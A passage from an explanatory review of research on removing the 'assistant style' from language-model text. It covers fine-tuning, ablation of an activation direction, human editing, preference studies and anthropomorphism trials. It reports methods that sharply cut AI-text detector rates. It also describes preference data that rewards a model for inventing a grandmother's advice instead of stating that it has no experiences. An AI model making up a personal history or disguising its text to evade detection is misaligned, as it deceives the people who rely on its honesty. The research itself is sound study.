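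With the new style, the models were worse at following explicit instructions. Scores on IFEval, which tests this, fell by 9.1 points for Llama, 3.0 for Qwen and 9.3 for Mistral. Scores on the other benchmarks changed much less.

### Fine-tuning on human behaviour

Centaur was trained on people's responses in behavioural experiments. When Binz and colleagues tested it on Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, its predictions of people's responses improved by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is more than twice the average loss of 0.11 for instruct models, although the two figures come from different models and tasks.

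Describing the participant to a model did not have the same effect. When Binz and colleagues put details such as age, nationality and education before the transcript, predictions barely changed (d between −0.02 and 0.02). A description may help a model sound like a certain kind of person without helping it predict what a particular person will do. Centaur's results concern choices and judgements, so they don't show whether its prose would also be more human-like.

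### Removing the difference inside the model

All these projects changed what a model learns. Anand and colleagues instead looked for the assistant style inside models that had finished training. As a model processes a token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these while a base model and its post-trained version continued the same texts, and averaged them for each model. The difference between the averages, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction:

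$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{post}}-\mu_{\text{base}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{post}}-\mu_{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

They then had the post-trained model write new text while they removed whatever part of its activations x lay along that direction:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot v)\,v$$

If the activations x were just two numbers, (2, 1), and the direction v were (0.6, 0.8), then x · v would be 2, and subtracting 2v from x would leave (0.8, −0.6). This removes the component along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If the text then looks less like an assistant's, the direction must help produce that style, which a difference between averages could not establish alone.

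The table shows seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Flagged by Pangram before removal (%) | Change after removal (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100.0 | −98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 98.2 | −95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 99.8 | −73.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0 | −36.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99.2 | −9.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 99.0 | −6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 95.6 | −5.8 |

Detection fell by 73 to 98 points in seven models. Anand and colleagues count eight in their text but give individual results for only seven. As a control, they removed random directions from four of the models. The most effective random direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by at most 1.6 points, while removing the direction they had calculated lowered it by at least 69.8.

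This is good evidence that, in many models, much of what Pangram detects depends on a single direction. It is weaker evidence about style as a whole, because the researchers used Pangram to choose which layer's direction to remove, and other detectors' rates usually fell less. For Gemma, Binoculars' rate fell by only 20.8 points. Directions chosen with different detectors also had different effects, so the detectors probably respond to partly different features.

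Removing the direction affects more than style. On a five-point scale, an AI judge rated the altered text about three-quarters of a point lower than ordinary post-trained text for both fluency and relevance. Much of the altered text was plainer, with fewer rhetorical flourishes and less formatting, but one academic essay on Chinese culture became ungrammatical. Such damage could explain some of the fall in detection. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out, because removing a random direction probably changes the text very little.

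Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were exceptions. Pangram still flagged more than 89% of their text after the removal of one direction, so these models had kept the style.

In Tülu 3, the intervention lowered Pangram's detection rate by as much as 59 points after supervised fine-tuning. After DPO, it lowered the rate by 12 points for news and 4 for scientific abstracts, and made no difference for essays, fiction or opinion pieces. Anand and colleagues conclude that the removable signature is generally strongest after supervised fine-tuning. DPO may still have added substantially to the style, because a style can become harder to remove without becoming weaker.

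The directions for Tülu 3's successive versions were associated with very similar words, with similarities above 0.9, where 1 is identical. DPO may therefore have given the model more ways to produce the same style, although nobody has tested this explanation. In Olmo 3, by contrast, removing the direction from the supervised fine-tuned version raised Pangram's rate for four of the five kinds of text. Where the style is represented seems to depend on the model and its training, so success with one direction in Gemma doesn't mean the same method will work in Olmo.

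### Editing a draft by hand

Writers can also edit machine text themselves. In Baumler, Bao and colleagues' *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people worked on texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote some of these alone, and for others they supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words from an OpenAI model and edited it to sound like themselves.

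Some people simplified flowery phrases, changing "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added British spellings or religious language, and a few added clichés of their own. The researchers measured the changes in style with LUAR, a neural network for comparing authors' styles. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's unassisted writing and away from machine text (standardized effects of 0.55 and −0.41), but the edited drafts remained much closer in style to machine text than to the person's own writing. They also resembled one another more than the unassisted texts did.

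The writers didn't notice this gap. They rated their edited drafts as representing their style just as well as the texts they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. They may have missed traces of the model, or LUAR may count features that they don't consider part of their style. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to them because their unassisted texts were for different tasks, and a person may write an apology letter in a different style from their wedding vows.

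### Whether people want human-like text

If people preferred text that sounded human, ordinary preference training would already push models in that direction. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested this by scoring the tone of answers in five preference datasets. Their score, HumT, uses GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said":

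$$\text{HumT}(s)=\log\frac{P(\text{He said }s)+P(\text{She said }s)}{P(\text{It said }s)}$$

On the measure of human-like tone, a greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. In all five datasets, preferred answers had a less human-like tone than rejected ones. The largest gap was only about 4%, in PRISM, a dataset with many questions about values and politics. For greetings, however, the preferred answers scored about 3% higher.

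HumT measures whether a text sounds like an individual speaking, which is narrower than whether a person could have written it, so an encyclopedia entry written by a person would get a low score. It also scores only the first 300 characters, where phrases such as "Happy to help!" tend to appear. The answers being compared differ in many other ways too. In one published pair, the rejected answer was a model's claim to be 30 years old, which people may have disliked because it was false.

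To test the preference more directly, Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on 500 pairs whose preferred answer had the less human-like tone. People chose this model's answers for 40% of prompts and the original's for 36%, not a significant difference. Some liked the original's friendliness, while others found the new answers more concise or objected to software saying it was sorry. A comparison model, trained on 500 randomly chosen preference pairs, also became less human-like in tone. This is some of the clearest evidence of how preference training itself affects tone, because DPO was the only difference between the model before and after.

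In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), 100 participants compared AI answers with real ones from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They chose which answer seemed more human-written and, separately, which they would rather like or endorse. Some AI answers came from a plain request and others from a prompt that included a real answer as an example. For a third set, the researchers had a model find and rewrite passages that over-explained their reasoning.

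| AI answers | Judged more human than the real answer (%) | Preferred to the real answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 6.7 | 60.4 |
| With a real example | 25.4 | 63.4 |
| With over-explained passages rewritten | 31.1 | 67.4 |

People usually recognized the answers from a plain request as less human and still preferred most of them. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, by contrast, readers generally preferred human text when they could identify it. Asking people which text seemed more human and which they preferred at the same time may have influenced their responses. The rewriting made text seem more human without making it less popular, so sounding human and being liked need not conflict. However, the differences in preference are too small to be conclusive.

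Voters on these sites may have different preferences again. Among 1.17 million real answers, those with more emotional appeal and more memorable wording tended to rank higher, while explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues asked models to write for higher engagement, the models added more explicit reasoning.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 76.2% said they would prefer a more human-like chatbot. When participants explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, they most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), its understanding of their perspective (24.4%) and its response speed (22.5%). A chatbot could improve on all of these without adding pleasantries,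 so this preference conflicts less with Cheng and colleagues' results than it seems to.

The purpose of the conversation matters too. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Raters gave an average empathy score of 3.71 to replies by people with a background in psychology, and between 4.14 and 4.20 to replies by three language models. The title suggests that the models' replies followed a template, so readers can evidently value warmth in templated text.

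### Deception and over-trust

Sounding human can require a model to say false things about itself. In one of Çalık and Akkus's training pairs, the preferred answer recalls advice from the speaker's grandmother, while the rejected answer explains that a language model has no personal experiences. DPO on this pair rewards an invented memory over a true statement. A model could learn contractions, shorter sentences and a less formulaic structure without learning to claim a family, but only if the preference data doesn't tie that style to invented personal experiences.

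Cheng and colleagues found that answers with a more human-like tone also scored higher for social closeness (a correlation of 0.87) and warmth (0.45), and lower for social status (−0.80). They argue that closeness and warmth could encourage people to trust or depend on a model too much. But the correlations compare scores that GPT-2 assigned to text, so they don't show that anyone trusted a model more. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) also warns that the behaviours some users value most, such as sympathy and support, may carry the greatest ethical risks.

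In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust in their chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, varied its response speed, used informal language and behaved warmly. People sent it more messages than they sent the most machine-like version (d = 0.25), but entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to each in a game with real incentives (d = 0.002).

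The average does not show possible differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like design seemed to increase self-reported trust, while in Japan a version with the human-like name and manner, but without the added warmth, seemed to reduce it. These results are tentative because each version had only about 100 people per country. The participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and they discussed everyday subjects such as food. People who ask for medical advice, or who believe a person is replying, might respond quite differently.
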